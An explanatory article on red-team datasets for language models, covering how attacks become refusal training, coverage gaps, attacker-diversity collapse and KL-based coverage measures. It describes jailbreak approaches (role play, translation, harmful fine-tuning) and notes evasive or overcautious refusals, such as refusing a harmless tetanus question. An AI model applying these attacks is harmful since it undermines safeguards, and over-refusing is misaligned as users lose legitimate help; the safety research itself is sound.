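# Coverage of red-team datasets and whether they can teach refusals where a model rarely goes

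## How red-team data become refusals, and what they can miss

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find and fix its failures. People or programs send a chatbot requests meant to draw out insults, dangerous instructions or private information, and the recorded prompts and responses form a red-team dataset. Developers use these datasets to test models and to train them to refuse harmful requests, with or without an explanation.

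Red-team data mostly record how one model responded to the requests a particular group of people made. A developer wants the resulting refusals to also cover requests that no attacker tried and responses that the model has not yet given. Whether they do depends on what is missing from the data.

### Models as probability distributions

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any exact wording is improbable. For example, a response of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of less than one in a thousand. Safety depends on the total probability across wordings. If a model can decline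 a request in a thousand phrasings whose probabilities total 70 percent, it refuses seven times in ten.

Researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

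A base model is the policy after pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and before any training to refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with only pre-training refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful queries, so the statement in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models do not refuse harmful requests now looks too strong. Refusals in the pre-training text may account for part of this. Some developers put them there on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. Even at the top of the reported range, the model failed to refuse in more than half of cases.

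### From an attack to a refusal

An attacker might ask a model for a cruel limerick about a named colleague. The model produces one or more responses, and a person or a classifier labels each one as harmful or acceptable. The developer then supplies or selects the response the model should have given. Training raises the probability of that response and usually lowers the probability of the limerick.

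Developers differ most in where they get the better response. Some write it themselves. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) paired every harmful query with a line drawn at random from 20 fixed templates, all variations on "I can't assist with that." Others have a model write it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model trained to be helpful criticised and revised its own answers, producing four revisions for each red-team prompt. Developers can also choose the response from a set of candidates. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues sampled several responses from the model in training, scored them for helpfulness and harm, and used the best of the safe ones as the preferred answer.

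Most developers repeat this loop. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle, in which the red team's findings shape the next safety dataset, and reports that repetition dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. Newer pipelines automate the loop. In both *ReSI* (2026) and *Safin-1.5* (2026), attack programs probe the current model in every round, and the successful attacks become its next training data. Refusal training is also rarely the only safeguard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pre-training text, training a separate copy of the model on safety data, and then merging what that copy had learned with the skills of a more capable one.

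### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early collection of red-team data, which comes from the AI company Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the company paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and make it behave badly. The workers received a short list of example topics and otherwise chose their own. Roughly 50 of them produced about 80 percent of the attacks.

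Without the workers knowing which, the assistant ran on one of four types of model:

- a plain language model, given a single sample conversation so that it would act as an assistant;
- a prompted model, given 14 sample conversations that were helpful, honest and harmless;
- a rejection-sampling model, which generated 16 responses and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce responses that the same scoring model rated highly.

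Each type of model came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks, or 46 percent, because Anthropic needed that model's responses to train the scoring model.

After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Each record contains the transcript, the model's type and size, the worker's short description of the plan, an automatic harmlessness score, and the worker's own rating of success from 0 to 4. About 35 percent of attacks succeeded by the workers' ratings. That figure is uncertain because other reviewers who rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts showed only poor to fair agreement on what counted as success.

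No one writes down in the record what the assistant should have replied, so it had to learn refusals from the comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They treated the response that the worker had passed over as the better of each pair, and trained a preference model (the scoring model above) on about 42,000 of these red-team comparisons and a similar number about helpfulness. The assistant then generated responses to prompts from the collection and to several hundred thousand model-written ones, with the preference model's score as its reward.

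RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though Ganguli and colleagues suspected that this was largely because they were evasive. All four types still gave some harmful responses. Bai and colleagues traced another problem to how they had collected their data. Their workers had steered each conversation towards the worse response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, no good examples of how to handle a harmful request. A model could probably get a very good score just by saying "I can't answer that". At one stage, many of their models had learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have workers choose the better response instead.

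Developers kept using the approach in later models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, credits the dataset as the source of the two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, that Google DeepMind later built into Gemini and Meta into Llama 2.

### Three gaps

Ganguli and colleagues say plainly that their data are incomplete. Incompleteness comes in three kinds, however, and they call for different remedies.

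Some requests are missing from red-team data because nobody sent them. A red team that writes only in English, for example, won't ask for a cruel limerick in Welsh. The models Anthropic attacked had learned from Python code as well as prose, but none of the attacks asked for a harmful program. The released data also contained no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, though the company's own staff found that this worked. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports how several open models responded to 200 harmful requests in English and to translated variants across 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English originals and with 13.7 percent of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, however, complied more often in English (13.0 percent) than in translation (5.3 percent), and Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1 percent throughout.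 A model's behaviour on requests that nobody sent is therefore unknown, and it may turn out to be fine.

In other cases the data include the request but not the harmful response, because the model gives that response so rarely. Suppose the attacked model answers the English limerick request with gentle teasing 9,999 times in 10,000 and with something vicious once. A worker who sees two responses has a one in 5,000 chance of catching the vicious one. A rate of this order is realistic, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Common shortcuts make such responses even harder to find. Neuwinger and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which yields one response per prompt and cannot reveal a rare one. The *Safin-1.5* pipeline keeps only attacks that drew an unsafe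 response, so a request that happened to get a safe one adds nothing to that round's attack data.

The last gap is a lack of refusals to learn from. If the model writes the cruel limerick every time, eight samples give eight cruel limericks. A labeller can rank them from worst to mildest, but none of them is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty in their selection method, and they skipped any prompt for which none of the sampled responses was safe enough. That is a sensible way to keep bad examples out, but it also means that the prompts a model handles worst are the most likely to drop out of its safety training. A developer can get round this by writing the refusal, but the model is then trained on text that it would almost never have produced.

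Using more attackers, and more varied ones, helps find requests missing from the dataset, and sampling more responses per prompt helps find harmful responses that the model rarely gives. Neither does much to produce a refusal that the model almost never gives, so a person or another model has to write it.

### Why behaviour that nobody saw still matters

A harmful response that never appeared in tens of thousands of attacks can still matter once a model has many users. If a model gives such a response once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, while a billion requests from the public would produce about a thousand cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in scale to explain why a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it is in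 wide use.

The probabilities of a model's responses can also change after red-teaming, when companies and individuals fine-tune the released model, or train it further, on their own data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to open a response with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut that probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. In one test reported in *DataShield* (2026), a Llama 3 model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.75 percent to 60 percent after fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, even though a filter had already removed the fifth of the examples it rated riskiest. The effect is hard to predict, since fine-tuning on Alpaca, another ordinary collection, left Llama 3 about as safe as before but made Qwen2.5 much less safe.

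A model that writes broken code does little harm by agreeing to write a malicious program, and a red team may reasonably ignore the attempt. A more capable successor that agrees just as readily could do more harm because its code works. New uses raise a similar problem. Anthropic's workers attacked a chat assistant, and Ganguli and colleagues note that they did not examine the same kind of model inside a recommendation or auto-complete system.

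### Coverage

Researchers discuss all of these gaps as problems of coverage, meaning how well the distribution that produced the data reaches the prompts and responses that matter under another distribution. That second distribution might be what the public will ask, how a later model will respond, or how a model that refuses properly would respond. A dataset's coverage therefore depends on the second distribution. For example, Anthropic's comparisons may cover the insults of a 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 quite well but barely cover the code its successors write.

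A dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. Some of Anthropic's workers filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, and a thousand such attacks add little to the first few. Coverage is also a matter of degree. A response that the source of the data gives once in a million tries is possible but practically absent, so formal definitions compare how probable a response is under each of the two distributions.

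Thin coverage alone does not determine what a model will learn. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model only on responses written by models. When they showed it two human-written answers to a question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a confident, subtly wrong answer over one that admitted ignorance, perhaps because it had seen nothing like either. Yet in conversations with other chatbots, it gave clearly lower scores to the responses that people had marked as harmful, even though those conversations probably looked quite unlike its training data.

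## Why collected attacks cluster around known failures

Red-team datasets usually hold many examples of a few kinds of failure and almost none of the rest. Collecting more attacks does not necessarily fix this, because each step narrows the range of failures that reaches the next. Attackers try topics they know, the model mostly gives its more likely responses, developers often keep only the attacks that succeed, and attackers then imitate those successes.

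### Familiar topics

When people write attacks, they ask for harms they have heard of. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly chose their own topics, and the lists that researchers write have much the same origin. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to build an unusually broad test of refusals in *HarmBench*. They had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary to write harmful requests by hand. This is a sensible way to collect harms that developers already want to prevent, but it is likely to miss harms that no policy mentions. They also removed or reworded requests that many people would make for harmless reasons, which left few borderline cases.

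Attack programs often start from a list like this too, so they vary the wording of the requests more than the subject.

### Responses the model is likely to give

Mazeika and colleagues found that average attack success rates across many open models were similar for every category of harm except copyright, but individual models differed a lot. Misinformation was the easiest category to elicit from Llama 2 and the GPT models, while for Baichuan 2 and Starling it was chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A team that attacks only one model will therefore collect many attacks in the categories where that model is weakest.

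Rare responses may not turn up at all. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the response at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives a particular response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a red team that makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the chance is only about 32 percent even with 38,961 attempts, the size of Anthropic's collection. The team would need about 300,000 attempts to reach 95 percent, and it would probably still find only a handful of examples.

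These figures don't estimate what Anthropic's workers were likely to find, because people's attacks are not independent draws. The workers saw how the model responded and could continue with whatever seemed to work, and some reused templates. If 1,000 attempts consist of ten templates used 100 times each, and the model's response depends only on the template, there are only ten independent chances to find the 1-in-1,000 response, and the probability of seeing it falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. But a skilled worker who suspects a weakness can aim at it, and may raise the chance of a response from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

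The formula also does not apply to HarmBench, where Mazeika and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. Even a harmful response with a probability of 10 percent may never appear under this method, however often a team repeats the attack.

### Keeping only what worked

Discarding failed attacks makes a dataset less varied, because successful attacks tend to resemble one another more than attempts as a whole do. Developers still have a good reason to discard the failures, since the model already handles them well.

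In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model in three separate runs and recorded 110,592 attempted attacks, about a quarter of which succeeded. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared the successful attacks with all valid attacks for the same requests. It used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The successful attacks lay closer together in all 72 comparisons, one for each training update. Over the first three updates, the average distance between them was 13 to 27 percent smaller than among all valid attacks. The gap was already present at the first update, when the attacker was still untrained, so keeping only successful attacks can narrow a dataset even without training.

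Discarding failed attacks also hides what the team tried. If a dataset keeps only successful attacks and has none in Welsh, the model may have refused 500 Welsh requests, or nobody may have sent one. Anthropic's collection included the failed attacks, so readers can tell these cases apart.

### Copying what worked

People copy successful attacks when they reuse a template. An attacker model learns to do it through training. Tava used a common method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request. The attacked model responds to each of them, and a classifier gives a reward of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for anything else. Training then changes the probability of each attack according to its advantage:

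A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for attack i, r̄ is the average reward of the 16 attacks, and σ is their standard deviation.

If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.25. Training makes the successful attack more probable and the others less probable, including any that tried something new and narrowly failed. Two successes in the same group get the same advantage whether they are near copies or completely different, so training does not reward variety. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Training also cannot reinforce an approach that the attacker never tries.

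Even a small difference in success rate can let one approach dominate the collected attacks. For example, two approaches might each start as half of the attacks, with one working 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. If every new round copies the last round's successes in proportion, the better approach makes up about 99 percent of the attacks after 24 rounds, even though the other still works half the time.

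The attacks in Tava's follow-up developed in a similar way. Late in one run, 83 to 88 percent of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time and the others 52 percent. During the first half of training, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. These results fit the explanation above but don't prove it, because Tava did not measure whether each update made attacks like the earlier successes more likely. In the three original runs, how over-represented a strategy was among the successes barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next round.

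### How much variety attackers lose

The three original runs give the clearest measurements. Tava trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against Phi-4-mini, a smaller model that also learned to refuse successful attacks during the run. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and Phi-4-mini once. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. Tava averaged the embedding distances between the attacks for each request, added up these averages, and divided the total by the untrained attacker's total. A score of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety. Tava had set a threshold of 0.75 in advance, which represents a loss of a quarter of that variety.

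The runs ended with scores of 0.63 (95 percent interval 0.57–0.70), 0.61 (0.54–0.68) and 0.63 (0.57–0.70). Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent. The attackers did not lose variety steadily. Two of them became more varied at first, and no run met the threshold at the checks after four and eight rounds.

The intervals warrant caution because they reflect variation between requests but not between training runs, of which there were only three. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that the latest scores were below the threshold in every run, which can make the final results look more certain than they are. The attacks had also grown longer, roughly doubling in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks lay closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the scores rose to 0.71,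 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1. The attackers very probably lost variety, but perhaps less than the original scores indicate.

A more elaborate reward doesn't necessarily keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that GRPO tends to collapse the variety of an attacker's attacks, the result Tava set out to reproduce. The attacker earned credit for writing coherent prompts that followed an assigned strategy and for eliciting harmful responses, but not for making its attacks differ from one another. Two recent techniques meant to prevent such a collapse did not solve the problem.

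However, attackers can be both more successful and more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the successful attacks of an untrained Qwen3-8B model were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. A weak attacker may have found only one approach that works, in which case it improves by finding others.

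### Active Attacks

If the attacked model never changes, the same attack keeps working. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the attacked model at intervals to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts then earned little reward, so the attacker had to find different ones. After each retraining, they also reset the attacker to its starting state so that it would not keep repeating earlier patterns. They combined the prompts from every round into one dataset. Variety levelled off after about five rounds. The retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours.

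They compared this with three methods that left the attacked model unchanged. REINFORCE rewards an attacker only for the harmfulness of the responses. PPO + Novelty adds a bonus for prompts with unusual embeddings. GFlowNet takes a different approach and tries to sample many good prompts instead of seeking the best one. Ideally, it would send each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p_start(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

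where p_start(x) is the prompt's probability under the untrained attacker, r(x) is its average harm score, and β controls how strongly the score counts. Every prompt that the untrained attacker could write keeps some probability. With β at 0.1, however, a prompt that scores 0.9 gains a factor of about 55 over one that scores 0.5. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet still settled on prompts that were easy to find.

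The datasets were tested by fine-tuning copies of the attacked model to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacking every copy with prompts from all the methods. The table gives the share of attacks the copies withstood, averaged over four small open models. It also gives the hazard categories each method reached on one of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The categories come from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that distinguishes 11.

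| Source of the prompts | Hazard categories reached | Attacks withstood after training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 (non-violent crimes) | 81.5% |
| PPO + Novelty | 1 (non-violent crimes) | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 1 (privacy) | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 6 | 99.7% |

The published evidence for the category counts is a few example prompts per method, not a full tally, so the other methods may occasionally have produced prompts in a second category.

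Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks' prompts. Yun and colleagues describe this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attackers facing differently trained copies, so they don't measure an improvement in any one attacker. The 31 percent is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. But the averages for the other three models were between 24 and 31 percent, which makes it more believable that GFlowNet's data left a substantial gap.

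Tava's follow-up suggests that retraining the attacked model may not be enough alone to keep attacks varied. After 12 updates, an attacker facing an unchanging model scored 0.50 for variety, while one facing a model that also learned scored 0.89. After 24 updates, the scores were 0.52 and 0.55. With only one run of each kind, these differences could partly reflect chance, but retraining seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. Tava retrained the attacked model lightly, on at most 64 successful attacks at a time, and did not reset the attacker. Active Attacks retrained the model more thoroughly and reset the attacker, and either or both of these differences may explain its better result.

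### Repetition and apparent size

A dataset can grow much larger without covering any new behaviours. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues counted the distinct behaviours in several collections of harmful requests, treating reworded versions of the same request as one. They found 510 in HarmBench but only 58 in AdvBench, a popular collection with 520 entries. AdvBench therefore has about nine versions of each behaviour on average.

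Researchers still use AdvBench, and attack programs multiply its repetition. In each of Tava's original runs, the attacker practised on the same 96 AdvBench entries throughout. If the HarmBench count is right, the 110,592 attacks covered at most 58 distinct behaviours, an average of more than 1,900 attacks per behaviour. Those attacks may teach a model a lot about disguised versions of familiar requests, but they add nothing about harms that AdvBench leaves out.

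Repetition can also make a test look harder than it is. If a developer splits AdvBench at random into training and test halves, most behaviours will probably appear in both. A model that refuses the test requests may only have learned to recognise new wordings of harms it trained on, so the result is weak evidence that it would refuse requests for harms absent from its training data.

### Measuring which requests a dataset reaches

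Counting distinct behaviours exposes this sort of repetition, but the total depends on how "distinct" is defined. HarmBench's 510 behaviours include 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a stricter count might treat them as one behaviour applied to 100 works. Counting behaviours also leaves out differences in how people ask. A plain request for a cruel limerick counts as much as a thousand attempts to get one through stories, translations and invented emergencies, although a model may refuse the plain request and comply with the others.

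Developers can instead sort prompts into a taxonomy and see which categories are empty. Yun and colleagues measure this with categorical distance, which is effectively the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. It is 0 if every prompt is in the same category and about 0.83 if a large dataset is spread evenly over six. A taxonomy reveals neglected topics well, but only if someone thought to include them. However, a category can look well covered even when it contains few useful prompts. One of the prompts in Active Attacks' six categories asked for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. The question is harmless, and learning to refuse it would make a model worse.

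Attacks can also become less varied within categories even when they are spread evenly across them. In one of the original runs that Tava re-examined, the attacks became more evenly spread over strategies such as fictional framing and role play, while the average embedding distance between attacks that used the same strategy on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

Embedding distance can detect this kind of narrowing without predefined categories, but it can also miss it. Yun and colleagues found that PPO + Novelty and GFlowNet produced prompts that were fairly far apart in embedding distance, yet the example prompts from each method stayed within a single hazard category. The distance also depends on prompt length and the embedding model. Other similarity measures may give different results. In two of the runs in the follow-up, the average embedding distance between attacks on the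 same request fell by almost half, while a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed.

Since the three measures fail in different ways, a developer learns most by using them together. The number of distinct behaviours shows how much of the dataset is repetition, empty categories show which listed topics the team neglected, and embedding distances within a category show whether its prompts are all alike. The developer should run the same checks on the failed attacks, because an area with many failed attacks and no successful ones needs less attention than one that nobody has tried.

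## Measuring how well a reference policy covers a target policy

Counting behaviours and categories shows which requests a dataset includes, but not whether the model would ever give the response the developer wants. To study that, researchers compare two policies. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before refusal training. The target policy, π, is the model the developer hopes to end up with, which here refuses harmful requests. If the reference policy already refuses occasionally, samples from it will include some refusals for training to build on. Researchers measure how well the reference policy covers the target in several ways, which can give very different results for the same pair of models.

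### Density ratios and KL divergence

Most of the measures start from the density ratio, which is the probability of a response under the target policy divided by its probability under the reference policy:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. If the target policy refuses a request 99 percent of the time and the reference policy refuses it 1 percent of the time, the ratio for refusing is 99. A ratio below 1 means the target policy gives the response less often than the reference policy. High ratios are worrying because they belong to responses that the target policy has to give and the reference policy rarely gives.

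The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the target policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and has no upper limit. Song and colleagues call this version the reverse KL because the policy in training comes first. Estimating it requires responses from that policy. The forward KL swaps the two policies and averages over the reference policy's responses. If the target policy never gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, the forward KL is infinite, however similar the policies are otherwise. Refusal training aims to remove some responses altogether, so the reverse KL is more useful here.

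### Limits on the largest ratio

Song and colleagues define global coverage as a limit on the density ratio that holds for every possible policy π:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

The limit applies to every response y and every prompt x with ρ(x) > 0, where ρ is the prompt distribution. "Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response. The ratio for that response is 1 divided by its probability under the reference policy, so C_glo must be at least that large.

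C_glo is enormous for language models. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^T different sequences of length T. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, there are about 10^94 sequences. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one has a probability of about 1 in 10^94 or less, and C_glo is at least about 10^94. If the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, some responses have a probability of zero and no finite constant exists.

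The weaker condition in the same paper is local KL-ball coverage. A KL ball contains every policy whose divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is at most ε:

E_{x∼ρ}[ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ] ≤ ε

Local coverage requires the density ratio to stay below a constant C_ε only for policies inside the ball, so C_ε is never larger than C_glo and may be much smaller. Song and colleagues prove that some methods that train on fixed data require global coverage, while local coverage is enough for methods that sample from the current model.

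They also remark that C_ε is always finite. A policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives has an infinite KL divergence, so it lies outside every ball. But a finite constant can still be exponentially large. By their calculation, the ratio for a response can reach roughly

exp( ε / π(y | x) )

The largest ratios that a limit on KL divergence allows are for responses that the new policy gives only occasionally, because the divergence weights the logarithm of each ratio by the new policy's probability of giving that response. For example, a limit of 0.1 nats allows the new policy to give some response once in 200 times, even if the reference policy gives it about once in 100 billion times. The ratio is nearly 500 million and its logarithm is 20, but the response adds only 1/200 of that, or 0.1 nats, to the average. A model that answered a billion such requests would give this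 response 5 million times. A tight limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small C_ε, and Song and colleagues have to assume one.

### Three responses to one prompt

In an invented example with one harmful prompt, the reference policy complies in the usual way with probability 0.989, refuses with probability 0.01, and gives a rare, much more harmful response with probability 0.001. The target policy refuses with probability 0.99, complies in the usual way with probability 0.01, and never gives the rare response.

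The density ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 for refusing, about 0.0101 for complying, and 0 for the rare harmful response. The KL divergence is

0.99 · ln 99 + 0.01 · ln 0.0101 ≈ 4.549 − 0.046 ≈ 4.50 nats

Any policy that refuses 99 percent of the time has a divergence of at least about 4.5 nats from the reference policy, so a ball around the reference policy needs at least that radius to contain one.

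A ball of that size also contains policies that nobody wants. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from p to q. The divergence is smallest if all other responses shrink in proportion, in which case it is

q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For the rare harmful response, p is 0.001, and a limit of 4.50 nats lets q reach about 0.74. The table gives the same calculation for smaller limits. The two probabilities in each row belong to different policies, since no single policy reaches both.

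| KL limit | Highest probability of refusing | Highest probability of the rare harmful response | Largest density ratio (C_ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 nats | 8% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1.61 nats | 50% | 32% | 325 |
| 4.50 nats | 99% | 74% | 735 |

The 0.1-nat ball keeps the harmful response fairly rare, but it excludes the target policy, because no policy within it refuses this prompt more than 8 percent of the time. A ball large enough to include policies that refuse reliably rules out very little by itself, and its C_ε is not far below C_glo, which is 1,000 in this example. Something else, such as the rewards or the example responses, then has to steer training towards the refusal and away from the rare harmful response.

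The necessary ball shrinks quickly if the reference policy refuses more often. *SafeEvo* reports refusal rates from 15 to 48 percent for base models. If the reference policy refused this prompt at those two rates, a policy that refuses 99 percent of the time would be only 1.8 or 0.7 nats away, respectively. However, a model that refuses 15 percent of the time on average may refuse some prompts almost every time and others almost never, and the prompts it almost never refuses most need training.

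### Rare and missing prompts

The KL limit applies to an average over prompts, so a policy can change completely on a rare prompt and still stay within a small limit. Suppose the prompt in the example makes up 1 in 1,000 of all prompts, and the policy changes nowhere else. Switching entirely to the rare harmful response gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, on that prompt, but adds only 0.007 nats to the average. A limit of 0.1 nats would allow this switch on any prompt that makes up less than about 1.4 percent of the total. C_ε then reaches the full 1,000, because it is a maximum over prompts.

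The same arithmetic applies when training makes a model safer. If harmful requests like this one make up 1 percent of prompts, a model can learn to refuse them 99 percent of the time while adding only about 0.045 nats to the average divergence. A small average divergence is therefore poor evidence that training has neither improved nor worsened a model's response to harmful requests. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting the divergence on harmful prompts separately.

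Neither condition takes account of prompts with ρ(x) = 0. If ρ describes a red team's prompts, both conditions can hold however the model responds to requests the team never sent. If the team sent a request only rarely, the density ratio for refusing it is multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's frequency in public use to its frequency in the red team's data. For example, if the public sends the request 50 times as often as the red team did, and the density ratio for refusing it is 99, that prompt and refusal would occur together 4,950 times as often with a well-behaved model in public use as in the developer's samples.

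### The coverage profile

One extreme ratio is enough to determine C_glo or C_ε, even if the target policy almost never gives the response in question. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead measure how much of the target policy's output has a high ratio. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π_ref) = P[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≥ N ]

where the prompt x comes from the prompt distribution and the response y from the target policy. Lower values mean better coverage. Chen and colleagues study pre-training, so they compare a model with the source of its training text, but the definition works for any two policies. In the three-response example, the profile is 0.99 for every N up to 99 and 0 for anything higher.

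In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a scoring rule picks the best, much as Anthropic's rejection-sampling model chose among 16. If the target policy gives a response N times as often as the reference policy, the reference policy needs roughly N attempts to produce it as reliably as the target policy does in one.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M · ln(1/δ) attempts bring the average reward to within Cov_M + δ of the target policy's. Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With M = 100 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 922 attempts for the three-response example, although a direct calculation shows that 390 are enough.

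They also prove that best-of-N sampling can fail when coverage is poor. For any N, there is some reward for which it falls short of the target policy by at least half of Cov_2N. Their proof uses a reward that counts a response as good only if its ratio is at least 2N. That reward would be contrived for many tasks, but it fits refusal training well, because the reference policy rarely gives the response the developer wants. With 49 attempts in the example, the theorem's lower bound on the shortfall is 0.495, and the actual shortfall is 0.60.

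No cleverer way of choosing among the samples can escape this cost entirely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Block and Polyanskiy on imitating a target policy with nothing but samples from a reference policy. For a tolerance of ε, any method needs at least M samples, where M is the smallest number for which

Σ_y max( π(y | x) − M · π_ref(y | x), 0 ) ≤ ε

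In the example, only refusals contribute to the sum. With a tolerance of 0.1, the condition becomes 0.99 − 0.01M ≤ 0.1, and the smallest M that satisfies it is 89.

### Why KL divergence predicts success less well

KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio, while the coverage profile describes its whole distribution. Two models can have the same mean but differ in how likely they are to produce a refusal in repeated attempts. Suppose the target policy always refuses harmful requests. Model A refuses each request 37 percent of the time. Model B always refuses nine requests in ten, but refuses the tenth once in about 22,000 attempts. The target policy's KL divergence from each model is 1 nat. With 16 attempts per request, model A produces at least one refusal 99.9 percent of the time, while model B does so for about 90 percent of requests. The coverage profile distinguishes the two models,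 since Cov_16 is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B.

KL divergence can also make a task look hopeless when it isn't. Chen and colleagues derive a bound that converts one measure into the other:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

for N above e (about 2.72). With the 4.50 nats of the three-response example, N would have to be about 10^20 before this bound fell to 10 percent. The true profile drops to zero just above 99.

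Long responses make the problem worse, because KL divergence adds up differences over every token. If the reference policy gives a response one time in a trillion, making it a million times rarer changes nothing in practice but still increases the KL divergence. If the target policy gives a response 1 percent of the time and the reference policy never does, the KL divergence is infinite, but that response adds only one percentage point to the coverage profile at any N.

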